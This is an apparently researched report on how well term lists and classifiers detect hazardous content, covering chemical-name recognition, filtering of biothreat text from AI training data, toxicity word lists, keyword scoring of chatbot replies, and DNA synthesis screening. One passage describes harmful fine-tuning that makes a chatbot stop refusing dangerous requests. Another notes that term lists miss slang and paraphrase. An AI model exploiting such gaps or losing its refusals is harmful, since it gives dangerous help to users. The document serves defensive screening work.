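In a much larger test, recall grew slowly with the length of the list. Akhondi, Hettne and colleagues (2015), in *Recognition of chemical entities*, ran ten dictionaries over 7,030 abstracts from the annotated CHEMDNER collection. The smallest dictionary that performed well came from ChEBI, a hand-curated database of biologically interesting chemicals. Its 85,000 terms reached a recall of 39.7% after the researchers excluded some common words. PubChem's 19.4 million terms, more than 200 times as many, reached 57.9%.

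That recall is higher than the 0.49 that Hettne and colleagues described in 2009 as the highest achievable for a pure dictionary, although the texts were different. Removing the excluded words had an even larger effect here, raising PubChem's precision from 17.4% to 61.1% while lowering recall by 1.1 percentage points. One of those words was "In", the symbol for indium, which the software picked out 32,367 times although the experts had marked it as a formula only five times.

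Akhondi and colleagues then built a combined system from two dictionaries, a set of patterns for product codes, and LeadMine, a commercial program that uses rules to read systematic names. Lowe and Sayle (2015) explain in *LeadMine* that experts write the grammar for these names, so the program can recognize names that nobody has listed. It can also correct spelling errors, and its maintainers can trace each mistake to the grammar or dictionary that caused it. In the combined system, LeadMine found 3,945 systematic names that every other component missed.

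To repair the combined system, the researchers added every name it had missed in the 7,030 abstracts to its dictionary and excluded every term that had caused a false alarm. They then tested the repaired system on 3,000 other abstracts.

| Combined system | Recall, same abstracts | Recall, new abstracts | Precision, same abstracts | Precision, new abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 62.8% | 64.6% | 70.9% | 73.1% |
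| After repairs | 87.6% | 71.6% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

Recall rose by 25 percentage points on the abstracts that had supplied the missing names, but by only 7 points on new ones. Precision rose by 15.5 points on the first set and 9.4 on the second, so more of that gain carried over. False alarms often come from the same few words, as Wren found, but the next missed name is often a different one. Testing on the abstracts used for the repairs overstated recall by 16 percentage points.

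### Dictionaries and trained recognizers

Trained recognizers, such as Wren's program, can find names that are on no list. In the 2009 paper, Hettne and colleagues ran another recognizer, OSCAR3, on the same 100 abstracts as Chemlist. OSCAR3 reached a recall of 0.82, twice Chemlist's, but its precision was 0.45. Its recall was between 0.79 and 0.84 for every type of name, and its advantage over Chemlist came entirely from types other than common names.

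Grego, Pesquita and colleagues (2012) made a similar comparison in *Chemical Entity Recognition and Resolution to ChEBI*, using 40 patents with 18,061 marked names. One method searched for exact matches with ChEBI's names. The other was a recognizer trained without a dictionary and tested on each patent after training on the other 39. The dictionary had 31% precision and 32% recall, while the recognizer had 66% precision and 50% recall.

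Nearly half of the marked names referred to chemicals with no entry in ChEBI, partly because patents describe new compounds. ChEBI also listed "can" as a name for calcium and "all" as a name for the sugar allose, and both caused many false alarms.

When any overlap with a marked name counted as a hit, the dictionary's recall rose to 71%, slightly above the recognizer's 68%, but its precision was still 21 percentage points lower than the recognizer's. Such partial matches could be enough for a screen that only has to flag passages for a reviewer, but not for one that has to identify the substance.

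In more recent work, dictionaries still have low recall, but recognizers no longer have to sacrifice precision. *Lit-OTAR framework for extracting biological evidences from literature* (Tirunagari, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the literature for possible drug targets. As part of that work, it compares a dictionary with BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical articles.

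| Study | Dictionary precision | Dictionary recall | Recognizer precision | Recognizer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hettne and colleagues, 2009 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Grego and colleagues, exact matches | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Tirunagari and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The studies used different texts and dictionaries, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The older recall figures are still largely accurate for dictionaries but out of date for recognizers.

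General-purpose language models can find chemical names without special training, but in published tests they are less accurate than smaller models trained for the task. These tests mostly use BC5CDR, a collection of 1,500 abstracts, and report the F measure. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* reports scores for GPT-4 of 0.80 with no examples and 0.83 with one. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.874 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, with five examples, compared with 0.950 for the best specially trained model. Later general models may have closed more of the gap.

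Specialized models seem to have reached a plateau on this test. In *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with eight billion parameters to write its findings as computer code. It scored 0.933, against 0.932 for PubMedBERT, a much older and simpler model. Other researchers had reported 0.950 for PubMedBERT, so its two reported scores differ by more than the scores of the two models.

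High scores on one collection also may not carry over to another. Leaman and colleagues point out that names in the test texts can also appear in the training texts, which lets a model score well by memorizing them. Collections also cover different parts of chemistry. Most of the chemicals in BC5CDR belong to the groups that contain ordinary drugs, while the full articles Leaman and colleagues examined include more inorganic chemicals and proteins.

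After a recognizer finds a name, software still has to identify the substance. Tirunagari and colleagues tried to link 123 million chemical mentions to entries in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds. They succeeded for 63% of the mentions but only 3.4% of the 2.2 million distinct names. A recognizer can thus find a rare name that software cannot match to any entry in its list.

### From scientific abstracts to chatbot answers

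Scientists write abstracts for specialists, while a chatbot often answers people who know only common names. A dictionary's recall could therefore be higher on chatbot text, since Chemlist handled common names best. But chatbots can also use other languages, slang and descriptions. Descriptions do not count as misses in any of these tests, because the experts marked only names.

Precision measured on these abstracts is even harder to apply to other text, because precision falls as chemical names become rarer. The 100 abstracts contained about 12 marked names each, far more than most everyday conversations would.

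These dictionaries were also meant to cover as many chemicals as possible. Chemlist averaged only six names per compound, while the NIST record for paracetamol has about 150 aliases. Someone compiling a short list of hazards could spend much more time on each substance, and might reach a higher recall for those substances.

One result from Grego and colleagues comes closer to this situation because it excludes every marked name whose compound was not in ChEBI. Exact matching found only 58% of the remaining names, and accepting partial matches raised this to 79%. The software could therefore miss a substance's name in the text even when the substance was on the list.

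## Term lists and classifiers compared on text for AI models

Developers of language models usually have to judge a whole text, such as when they decide whether to train on a document or show a reply to a user. A list that misses most names can still work well for this, because a long document gives it many chances to match. In published tests on text for AI models, the recall of term lists ranges from zero to 98%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the texts and in how the testers chose them.

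### A blocklist extracted from scientific papers

The highest figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed a subject from a language model's training text to test whether this would keep the model from learning it. They used biology related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They took 24,453 expert-chosen scientific papers on this subject and 66,360 papers on general biology from a public benchmark.

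The researchers built their list from 15,231 of the papers on the target subject. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, extracted specialized terms from each paper that rarely appear in general text. The researchers then gave the same model each term without its context and kept the term only if the model classed it as relevant to biological risk. Finally, they removed terms too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in papers on the target subject. This left 6,178 terms.

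A published sample of 100 terms includes names of viruses and broader laboratory vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "firefly luciferase", the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. The list therefore includes words specialists use when writing about a subject, as well as the names of particular hazards.

Because one term from the list is weak evidence, the software flagged a document only if it contained at least two. It flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, or roughly 35 million. One version of the filter deleted the flagged documents, and another passed them to a classifier, ModernBERT, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. In a smaller collection used for the last stage of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and the list and classifier together removed 4.96%.

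Even the most compute-intensive version of this filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model, because looking up words takes little computation and the classifier processed only the documents that the list flagged. The classifier can therefore correct the list's false alarms but can't recover documents that the list missed, so the two stages together can't have a higher recall than the list alone.

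### Two test sets with the same misses

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of documents.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark documents and rewritten versions | 58.3% | 98.0% | 0.73 |
| The same documents plus web pages | 44.0% | 98.2% | 0.61 |

The second recall figure does not independently confirm the first. The researchers took the extra web pages from those the list had already flagged, and Llama then labelled them as relevant or harmless, so none of these pages could be a miss. The published percentages and document counts imply about 194 misses in each set, out of 9,782 relevant documents in the first and 10,809 in the second. Recall rose slightly only because the second set contained another 1,027 relevant documents that the list had already flagged.

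The first set is a fairer test, but the rewritten documents make up three quarters of its relevant texts. A smaller Llama model had turned scientific papers into articles, lectures and exams. It was instructed to keep all technical terminology in the articles and lectures, and the list searches for that terminology. The remaining quarter came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. The 98% therefore measures the list's recall on technical writing similar to those papers, and is weak evidence of how well it would catch slang, other languages or descriptions in plain words.

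The precision figures also depend on the choice of documents. In the first set, the list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, which included general biology papers. The benchmark's compilers had used keywords to exclude papers close to the target subject, so an ordinary mix of biology papers might cause more false alarms.

The flagged web pages give a better idea of precision in practice. Llama labelled about 75,000 of them and classed only 11% as relevant, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases as relevant. If those labels are roughly right, about nine in ten of the pages the list flagged were harmless. The list and classifier together still deleted some harmless documents, including a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

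O'Brien and colleagues tested the trained models on the target subject instead of measuring recall on the training text, which would have required labeling too many documents. When they used only the list to filter the text, the model's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 43.0% to 35.4% (guessing would give 25%). On a version of the test that did not show the model the options, its score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%. The list must have removed much of the relevant text, but these scores can't show what kinds of document it missed. The benchmark's questions also came from the same sort of scientific papers as the list.

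The false alarms did little damage to the models. The average score on four tests of general ability was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the list alone, and 57.4% with the list and classifier. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, concludes in its summary of the work, *Deep Ignorance*, that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much. That may be true of training text, where developers can replace a deleted document with another, but blocking a user's harmless question leaves the user without an answer.

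### From 40% of names to 98% of documents

The list's 98% recall seems to conflict with the 40% that Hettne and colleagues found for their larger chemical dictionary. But the first figure counts documents, while the second counts individual names. Suppose that a list catches each mention of a hazard with a probability of 0.4, and that the result for one mention doesn't affect the result for another. A text with n mentions gets past the two-term rule only if the list catches none of them or exactly one. The chance that the list flags the text is therefore:

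Chance of at least two hits = 1 − 0.6^n − n × 0.4 × 0.6^(n−1)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a probability of 0.19, the recall of Hettne and colleagues' hand-checked dictionary.

| Mentions in the text | At least one hit (0.4 each) | At least two hits (0.4 each) | At least two hits (0.19 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% | 24% |
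| 10 | 99% | 95% | 59% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 98% | 70% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 92% |

Twelve mentions are enough to reach 98%, and a full scientific paper usually contains many more technical terms than that. The same list can therefore have a recall of 40% for names and 98% for documents. A two-term rule works poorly on short texts, however. It catches only 16% of texts with two mentions, and it can never catch a chatbot's one-line answer that names a hazard once.

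Real mentions are not independent, though, because writers repeat the same names. If a recipe uses the word "ghee" ten times and "ghee" is not on the list, the list misses all ten. A recipe that uses only one name has a 40% chance of being caught, however often the name appears, and no chance if the rule requires two different terms. If a recipe uses two names five times each, there is a 64% chance that at least one is on the list, but only a 16% chance that both are.

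Writers also tend to use either familiar or unfamiliar vocabulary throughout a text. Suppose that half of all texts use words that a list catches 80% of the time, and the other half are in a language that the list doesn't cover. The average recall for single mentions is still 40%. With ten mentions in each text, the list flags nearly every text in the first half and none in the second, so its document-level recall is about 50% instead of 95%. Longer texts would not help, because the list would also miss any extra mentions in the uncovered language.

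False alarms are also more likely in long documents. If a listed term turns up by chance once every five pages of harmless biology, a single page has about a 2% chance of containing two or more, while a 20-page paper has a 91% chance. This may partly explain why the blocklist flagged more than half of the harmless test documents but only 8.42% of web pages, although the subject matter also differs.

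### What a machine-built list implies for hand-built ones

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is not hand-built, so its 98% recall does not measure what people can achieve by writing down terms. Reading all 15,231 papers at ten minutes each would take one person about 2,500 hours. People who write lists from memory tend to think of the same common words, as Weller and colleagues' interviews showed, and would probably leave out many of the 6,178 terms.

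A shorter list might still do well on these documents, because it needs only two matches in a paper full of technical vocabulary, and a few hundred common terms might often supply them. Researchers would have to run a hand-written list on the same papers to find out. The good result for the extracted list suggests that people who compile lists by hand should include the general vocabulary of a subject as well as the names of hazards, at least if they are screening long documents and can tolerate many false alarms.

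Machine extraction also requires human work. Experts first had to select the papers, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark's datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make. The language model could then extract only the terms that occurred in those papers. A list drawn only from scientific papers will miss household terms and brand names, whether a model or a person compiles it.

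Term lists can miss text in languages they don't cover. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 cybersecurity keywords, which its developers used to estimate the percentage of training data that dealt with that subject. Because the list had only English terms, they used a language detector to exclude text in other languages from the analysis. That is reasonable for such an estimate, but a hazard screen that did the same would leave the excluded text unchecked.

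*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter that accepted many false alarms in return for high recall. The researchers were trying to remove discussion of AI from a model's training text, to see how reading about AI affects a model's behaviour. The filter flagged 9.30% of the text for the main stage of training and 7.88% for a later stage. The resulting models did about as well as others on general tests. Even so, the paper calls such a rule-based filter "likely unsuitable for production training runs" and suggests trained classifiers for greater precision.

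### Anthropic's list of named entities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared a term list with several classifiers in a project on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods. One searched for a list of named entities, the names of particular things that call for extra caution, and scored each document by the density of these names.

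This was the cheapest of the six methods. The most accurate, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, had an F measure of 0.96 but cost too much to run on the whole training collection. The researchers instead used a much smaller language model that they had trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues did not calculate an F measure for the named-entity list because they had designed it to catch only some of the kinds of harmful text in the test documents. Any harmful document outside the list's scope would have counted as a miss, so the score would have combined deliberate omissions with real failures. This is a good reason to omit an overall score, but it also means there is no figure for how well the list caught the text it was meant to catch. A test restricted to documents within the list's scope could have provided one.

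The researchers tested whether the list added anything to the trained classifier. They used both to flag documents, then trained models on what remained. The combination did not consistently improve the balance between removing weapons knowledge and preserving ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may already have caught most of the documents containing listed names. If so, the list was largely redundant in this filter, but it could still be useful where no classifier is available.

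Chen and colleagues' results also show that relying on scores from artificial documents is risky. They had no labelled collection, so they asked Claude to write the harmful and harmless test texts. The instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these. But when they added it to the actual filter as a second step after the smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered text knew slightly more about the harmful subjects than one trained on unfiltered text. They think real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones. The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*, where most of the relevant test documents were rewrites by a language model.

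Scoring documents by density avoids penalizing long ones for a few chance matches. But a long, otherwise harmless document with one dangerous paragraph also has a low density, so catching it means removing many harmless documents too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained classifiers to find the medical passages.

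For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens preserved more of the model's ability in biology than removing documents did. In the largest model, removing tokens reduced the ability to predict medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for removing documents. These results are for classifiers, and would probably be hard to match with a term list, because it can find the name of a medicine but not the surrounding sentences that explain how the medicine works.

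### Toxicity word lists for machine translation

Hand-built lists have been tested more directly in machine translation, where developers want to know whether a system has added an insult or obscenity. For *No Language Left Behind* (2022), researchers at Meta had human translators build lists of profanities, common insults and frequent hate speech terms in 200 languages. The software flags a translated sentence if it contains at least one entry as a whole word.

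Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used these lists to check translations of 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. They left out 27 other languages because the software could not reliably separate words in them, and two more because their lists contained too many words that are offensive only in some contexts. Native speakers then checked every flagged sentence and a sample of the unflagged ones in eight sets of translations.

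| Translations into | Flagged | False alarms | Precision | Unflagged sentences checked | Misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 100% | 279 | 0 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 100% | 271 | 0 |
| French | 898 | 1 | 99.9% | 276 | 8 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 99.1% | 279 | 7 |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 94.1% | 255 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 64.2% | 273 | 0 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 29 | 40.8% | 280 | 0 |
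| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | n/a | 280 | 2 |

The checkers found misses in less than 3% of the unflagged sentences. They were told to count a miss only if the sentence contained another form of a listed word, such as a plural that the compilers had forgotten, so they ignored offensive words that were missing from the list altogether. The result therefore does not mean that the lists had a recall of 97%.

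The share of misses among unflagged sentences can't replace a recall figure, because even a small share can mean low recall when far more sentences are unflagged than flagged. In the French sample, 8 of 276 unflagged sentences were misses, or 2.9%. If that share held for all of the roughly 472,000 unflagged French translations, the list would have missed about 13,700 sentences and caught 897, a recall of only 6%. This estimate is probably much too low, because the researchers drew the sample from the kinds of sentence most likely to cause offensive translations.

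The precision of such lists also varies with the text, so a list's precision on one system's output is a poor guide to its precision on another's. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes Meta's translation system, checked word-list matches in the system's output by hand. Only 16% of matches were truly offensive in translations from English. In translations into English, the share was 42%, compared with 80% for a comparison system.

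*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compared word lists with a classifier on the same sentences, which these checks of translations did not do. However, its sentences came from recordings of people speaking in 30 languages, which a speech recognition program turned into text. On average, the word lists had a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.35. The researchers generally fixed the classifier's precision at 0.3, or at the word list's precision if that was higher, and its recall averaged 0.58. The classifier's F measure was 0.38, twice the word lists' 0.19.

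The lists caught more than 80% of profanities but did much worse on hate speech and threats of violence, which people can express in ordinary words. Their recall ranged from zero in Mandarin and Urdu to 0.89 in Finnish. Adding more swear words would not help much in catching a veiled threat, just as adding more ingredient names would not help much with a recipe that describes whey without naming it.

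The average may overstate the lists' recall, because the researchers used the lists to help choose the recordings in 28 of the languages. This made sentences with listed words more common in the test than in ordinary speech. The researchers chose the English and Spanish recordings with a different program, and the lists' recall on those was 0.31 and 0.33. However, the speech recognition program may have garbled some offensive words, which would lower the lists' recall for reasons unrelated to their completeness.

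In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues justified word lists on the grounds that classifiers existed for only a few languages. Word lists have since largely lost this advantage, though they remain easier to inspect. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages, eight times as many as the word lists cover. On average, it has about an 86% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic sentence higher than a harmless one, compared with 80% for the MuTox classifier.

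### Counting harmful words in chatbot replies

A score that counts harmful words can even rank replies in the wrong order. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own tests of ways to protect a model's safety training, reported in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* Users can often train a chatbot further on their own examples, and harmful examples can teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The researchers measured the damage partly with a list of 31 keywords such as "illegal", "harm" and "fake". A reply got ten points for each different keyword it contained, up to 100.

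In a typical refusal, a chatbot might say that it cannot address a request because the information would be harmful and illegal. The software gives this refusal a score of 30 because it finds "address", "harm" and "illegal". A dangerous answer that contains none of the 31 keywords scores zero. The software also matches parts of words, so it finds "harm" in "harmless" and "drug" in "drugstore". An exact-word rule would fix those errors, but it would still match "illegal" in a refusal. The milk list has the same weakness, since a recipe with the words "no milk, butter or cream" matches three terms but contains no milk ingredient.

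Before the harmful training, all three protected models refused all ten test requests. Afterwards they refused between two and five, yet the average keyword score fell for two of the models and stayed the same for the third. The refusals had contained words that the score counted, and those words disappeared with them. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a separate moderation classifier from OpenAI to judge the content of replies.

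With only ten requests, the experiment is too small to show how often keyword scores mislead in general. Two runs with identical settings had average scores of 24 and 32 before the harmful training. But the refusal example doesn't depend on the sample size, because it follows from the scoring rule.

Phrase lists that detect refusals instead of harmful words avoid this reversal but make other errors. *INSEP* (2026), which presents a method for stopping people from removing a model's refusals, compares a keyword matcher with a language model acting as judge on 500 harmful requests. The two agreed on 88% of replies from a model protected by this method, but on only 65% of replies from a model with a different protection, where the keyword matcher missed evasive replies that never openly refused. The judge was wrong in 37 of the roughly 60 disagreements about the first model. The researchers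 checked only the disagreements, so they would have missed errors that both methods made.

A larger comparison also gives reason to doubt language model judges. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 ways of measuring harm on more than 3,500 pairs of requests and replies. Each method had to score harmful replies above harmless ones, some of which were irrelevant or useless answers to the same request. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1. ROUGE and METEOR, two older measures that compare a reply's wording with that of a known harmful answer, did better than the existing language model judges. Those judges tended to overrate replies that agreed to help but gave no useful information.

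Yang and colleagues nevertheless consider a search for harmful keywords insufficient, partly because a model may repeat words from the request. ROUGE and METEOR avoid some of these errors because they compare a reply with a complete answer to the same request. Testers can write such answers for a fixed benchmark, but a chatbot's operator can't write them for questions users haven't asked yet.

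## Blind tests of DNA screening databases

Companies that make DNA to order have an advantage over text screeners because they can check the molecule itself, whatever the customer calls it. Their databases of sequences of concern therefore show how complete a hazard list can be when naming isn't the main problem. In a blind test on clear-cut cases, six screening tools each caught at least 95% of the hazardous sequences. In a much larger test that included unclear cases, four tools agreed on little more than half of the sequences from listed organisms, mostly because biologists don't know what many genes do.

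### How software compares an order with a database

A DNA order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four building blocks of DNA. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and most groups of three stand for an amino acid, a building block of proteins. There are 64 such groups but only 20 common amino acids, so many groups are synonyms. Four of them stand for alanine, for example. Screening software therefore makes two comparisons. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), comparing the DNA letters finds identical or nearly identical sequences, while comparing the translated proteins can find a match even when the DNA letters differ.

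Neither comparison has to be exact. Similarity matching software lines up the order with a known sequence and measures how well they agree. A protein of 100 amino acids has 100 × 19 = 1,900 versions with one amino acid replaced, and nearly 1.8 million with two replaced. A list that requires exact matches would need an entry for each version, but similarity matching can cover them all with one entry.

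Loose matching rules work badly for chemical names such as "methyl" and "ethyl", but they work better for proteins, since similar proteins usually do similar jobs. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* (Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of a large database that groups proteins by similarity, in which only 0.62% of the members had inconsistent labels for their function. But a similarity rule can't catch a hazard that is unlike every entry in the database it checks against.

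*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes a free tool called the Common Mechanism. The first of its three steps compares the order with statistical profiles of sequences that contribute to disease or poisoning. Each profile represents a group of related sequences, including variants, much like a family definition.

The tool then searches public databases for the closest known sequence and checks whether the organism it came from is on a control list. If that organism is a listed bacterium or fungus, the tool looks for the gene in a collection of harmless ones, such as those any cell needs to stay alive, and clears the order if it finds a match. This last step works like the exception for "cocoa butter" in a list of milk terms.

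The Common Mechanism flags every sequence that matches a listed virus or toxin. Some genes from listed bacteria and fungi aren't known to be either harmful or harmless, and the company selling the DNA has to decide whether to investigate those. A flag prompts somebody to look at the sequence and check who the customer is, but doesn't automatically lead to a refusal.

These tools need the sequence itself. A developer could use one to check a chatbot's reply that spells out a gene letter by letter, but not a reply that only names or describes the gene.

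### Six tools and 999 fragments

*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST prepared 999 DNA fragments, about half of them hazardous, shuffled them and replaced their names with numbers. The developers of four screening tools ran the fragments through their own software and returned the results, and NIST ran two more tools itself. The researchers report sensitivity, also called recall, but do not reveal which result belongs to which tool.

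| Tool | Recall | Harmless fragments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| B | 96.6% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| C | 99.6% | 2.2% | 98.7% |
| D | 99.8% | 3.3% | 98.2% |
| E | 95.2% | 0.6% | 97.3% |
| F | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

These rates imply about 46 misses, including 41 by tools B and E, which together raised only about three false alarms. Tools C and D raised most of the false alarms but missed only about three hazardous fragments. Tools A and F made few errors of either kind, so a tool could have high recall on these fragments without many false alarms.

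All six tools were right about 923 of the 999 fragments, or 92%. Only one tool was wrong on 72 of the other 76, and two were wrong on the remaining four. A majority vote of the six tools was therefore right every time. If the tools had made their errors independently at the rates in the table, two tools would have been wrong on the same fragment about twice. The actual number, four, is small enough to suggest that the tools mostly had different weaknesses.

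That may not hold for harder sequences. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi warn in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the most frequently studied weaknesses tend to be shared across tools, partly because of errors in public databases. A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the tools make. Voting also doesn't help a company that runs only one tool. Depending on the tool, that company could have missed between one and 24 hazardous fragments in this test.

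### How NIST chose the fragments

NIST wanted fragments whose status nobody would dispute, and its selection method made high scores more likely. For the hazardous half, it started with bacterial and viral genes that public databases link to disease, and kept only those from organisms on the US government's list of restricted agents. It then compared these genes with 62,094 complete genomes and discarded any stretch that it also found in an unlisted organism. It drew 250 bacterial and 250 viral fragments at random from the roughly 10,000 that remained, and later dropped one bacterial fragment because it was too short.

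For the harmless half, NIST took 50 random fragments from each of five bacteria and five phages (viruses that infect bacteria). None of the ten is a known human pathogen, and one of the bacteria, *Lactobacillus acidophilus*, is common in yogurt.

The selection therefore left out most of the difficult cases. It included no harmful genes from unlisted organisms, no genes shared by listed and unlisted organisms and, at least by design, no harmless genes from listed organisms. A similar test of a milk list would include whole milk and roast potatoes but not lactose. This suits a test of minimum competence, and NIST based its pass marks on what all six tools could already achieve. However, a recall of 95% or more applies only to obvious cases.

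The hazardous fragments also came from public databases, some of which the tools use too. The test could not include hazards that no biologist has recorded, so it doesn't measure how many of those the tools would miss. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar advantage.

Precision would be much lower in daily use. According to Laird and colleagues, tools typically flag less than 5% of the sequences customers order, whereas half of the test fragments were hazardous. Tool D's precision was about 97% in the test, but it would be about 3% if only one sequence in 1,000 were hazardous and the tool's error rates stayed the same.

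Companies can run the same tool with different settings from the developers, so they may also get different results. NIST therefore planned to produce new test sets every month for the companies themselves. These tests matter more now that screening is no longer purely voluntary in the United States. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that a policy of November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen their orders, and that it gives NIST much of the work of implementing this requirement. The policy does not cover other buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close this gap.

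Some biosecurity specialists want harder tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic exercises where testers pose as attackers.

### Arguments over what counts as hazardous

Even after this careful selection, for 43 of the hazardous fragments, one or two tools gave a different result from NIST's classification. Laird and colleagues reviewed these cases with the developers and found that many were disputes over definitions, in which there was a reason for the tool to let the fragment through.

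One fragment came from a gene that a listed bacterium uses in its ordinary metabolism. A public database lists the gene as a virulence factor (a gene that helps the bacterium cause disease) because bacteria with a damaged copy cope less well with the body's defences. But harmless bacteria need closely related genes to live. One tool classified the gene as a "housekeeping" gene and cleared it. Screening guidance has never defined "housekeeping", so neither classification was clearly wrong.

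Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard of evidence in *The Case for Limiting ‘Sequences of Concern’*. They would require proof that a gene itself contributes to disease. An experiment showing only that the microbe does less harm without the gene would not be enough, because the microbe may simply need that gene to function. Under this standard, the evidence against the metabolic gene would be too weak.

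Other disputes arose because NIST and the tools used different reference databases. US guidance exempts a sequence that also occurs in an unlisted organism, so whether a sequence is flagged depends on which genomes the software searches. NIST searched only complete genomes. One tool also searched unfinished ones, found an exact match to one of the fragments in four unclassified bacteria, and let the fragment through. But a different classification system assigns those bacteria to a listed species, so the same fragment would count as hazardous under that system.

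Two more fragments had DNA sequences found only in listed viruses, but the proteins they encode also occur in unlisted relatives. The guidance doesn't specify whether the exemption applies to DNA or to protein. Two of the six tools cleared each fragment.

Better matching can't settle these cases, because somebody first has to decide what the list is meant to cover, as with lactose in milk lists.

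### False alarms on harmless relatives

At least one tool flagged 33 of the 500 harmless fragments. Of these, 17 were among the 50 fragments from K-12, a harmless strain of *E. coli* that biologists use every day. About a third of K-12's fragments therefore caused a false alarm, compared with less than 4% of those from the other nine organisms.

The likely reason is that K-12 is closely related to strains of *E. coli* that make people ill and that appear on a US export control list. A tool that matches by similarity will match much of K-12 to these strains. The export rules control only one of their toxin genes at the genetic level, so most of the resemblance is unrelated to the hazard. An entry that covers close variants can therefore also cover harmless relatives. This could be a considerable problem in practice because K-12 is so common in laboratories.

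Agreement between developers can reduce such errors. NIST also tested an older version of one of the six tools, from before its developer took part in exercises to agree on what to flag. Including this version raised the number of fragments that at least one tool got wrong from 76 to 214, so the old version made at least 138 errors. Its accuracy was therefore at most 86%, although its recall was already high. After the developer aligned its database with the others, the tool's accuracy rose above 97%.

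### A larger test that kept the unclear cases

The DNA synthesis industry has built its own test set, which includes the difficult genes. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from a working group of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's association. Four tools screened sequences from a group of viruses, a bacterium and a fungus. The researchers then sorted the sequences into those to flag, those to clear, those for which a flag was optional, and those for which the tools gave conflicting results.

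For the viruses, 99.87% of sequences ended up in the "flag" group, and the few exceptions included mislabelled database entries. The tools were consistent on 98.4% of the fungal sequences, but for about five in six of these the shared result was "optional", meaning no tool could determine whether the gene was harmful or harmless. For the bacterium, they were consistent on 88.9% of sequences, and more than a third of those results were "optional". The conflicts over the other 125 bacterial sequences involved 18 kinds of gene or poorly labelled material. Thirteen of these were genes that the working group considered low-risk but whose legal status was uncertain.

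In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on about 1.1 million sequences from listed organisms and toxins, their unlisted relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA. The tools agreed on whether to flag 80.5% of all sequences, but only 52.8% of those from listed organisms and toxins. Within that listed group, the tools gave conflicting results for 8.5% of sequences, and the remaining 39% or so were "optional".

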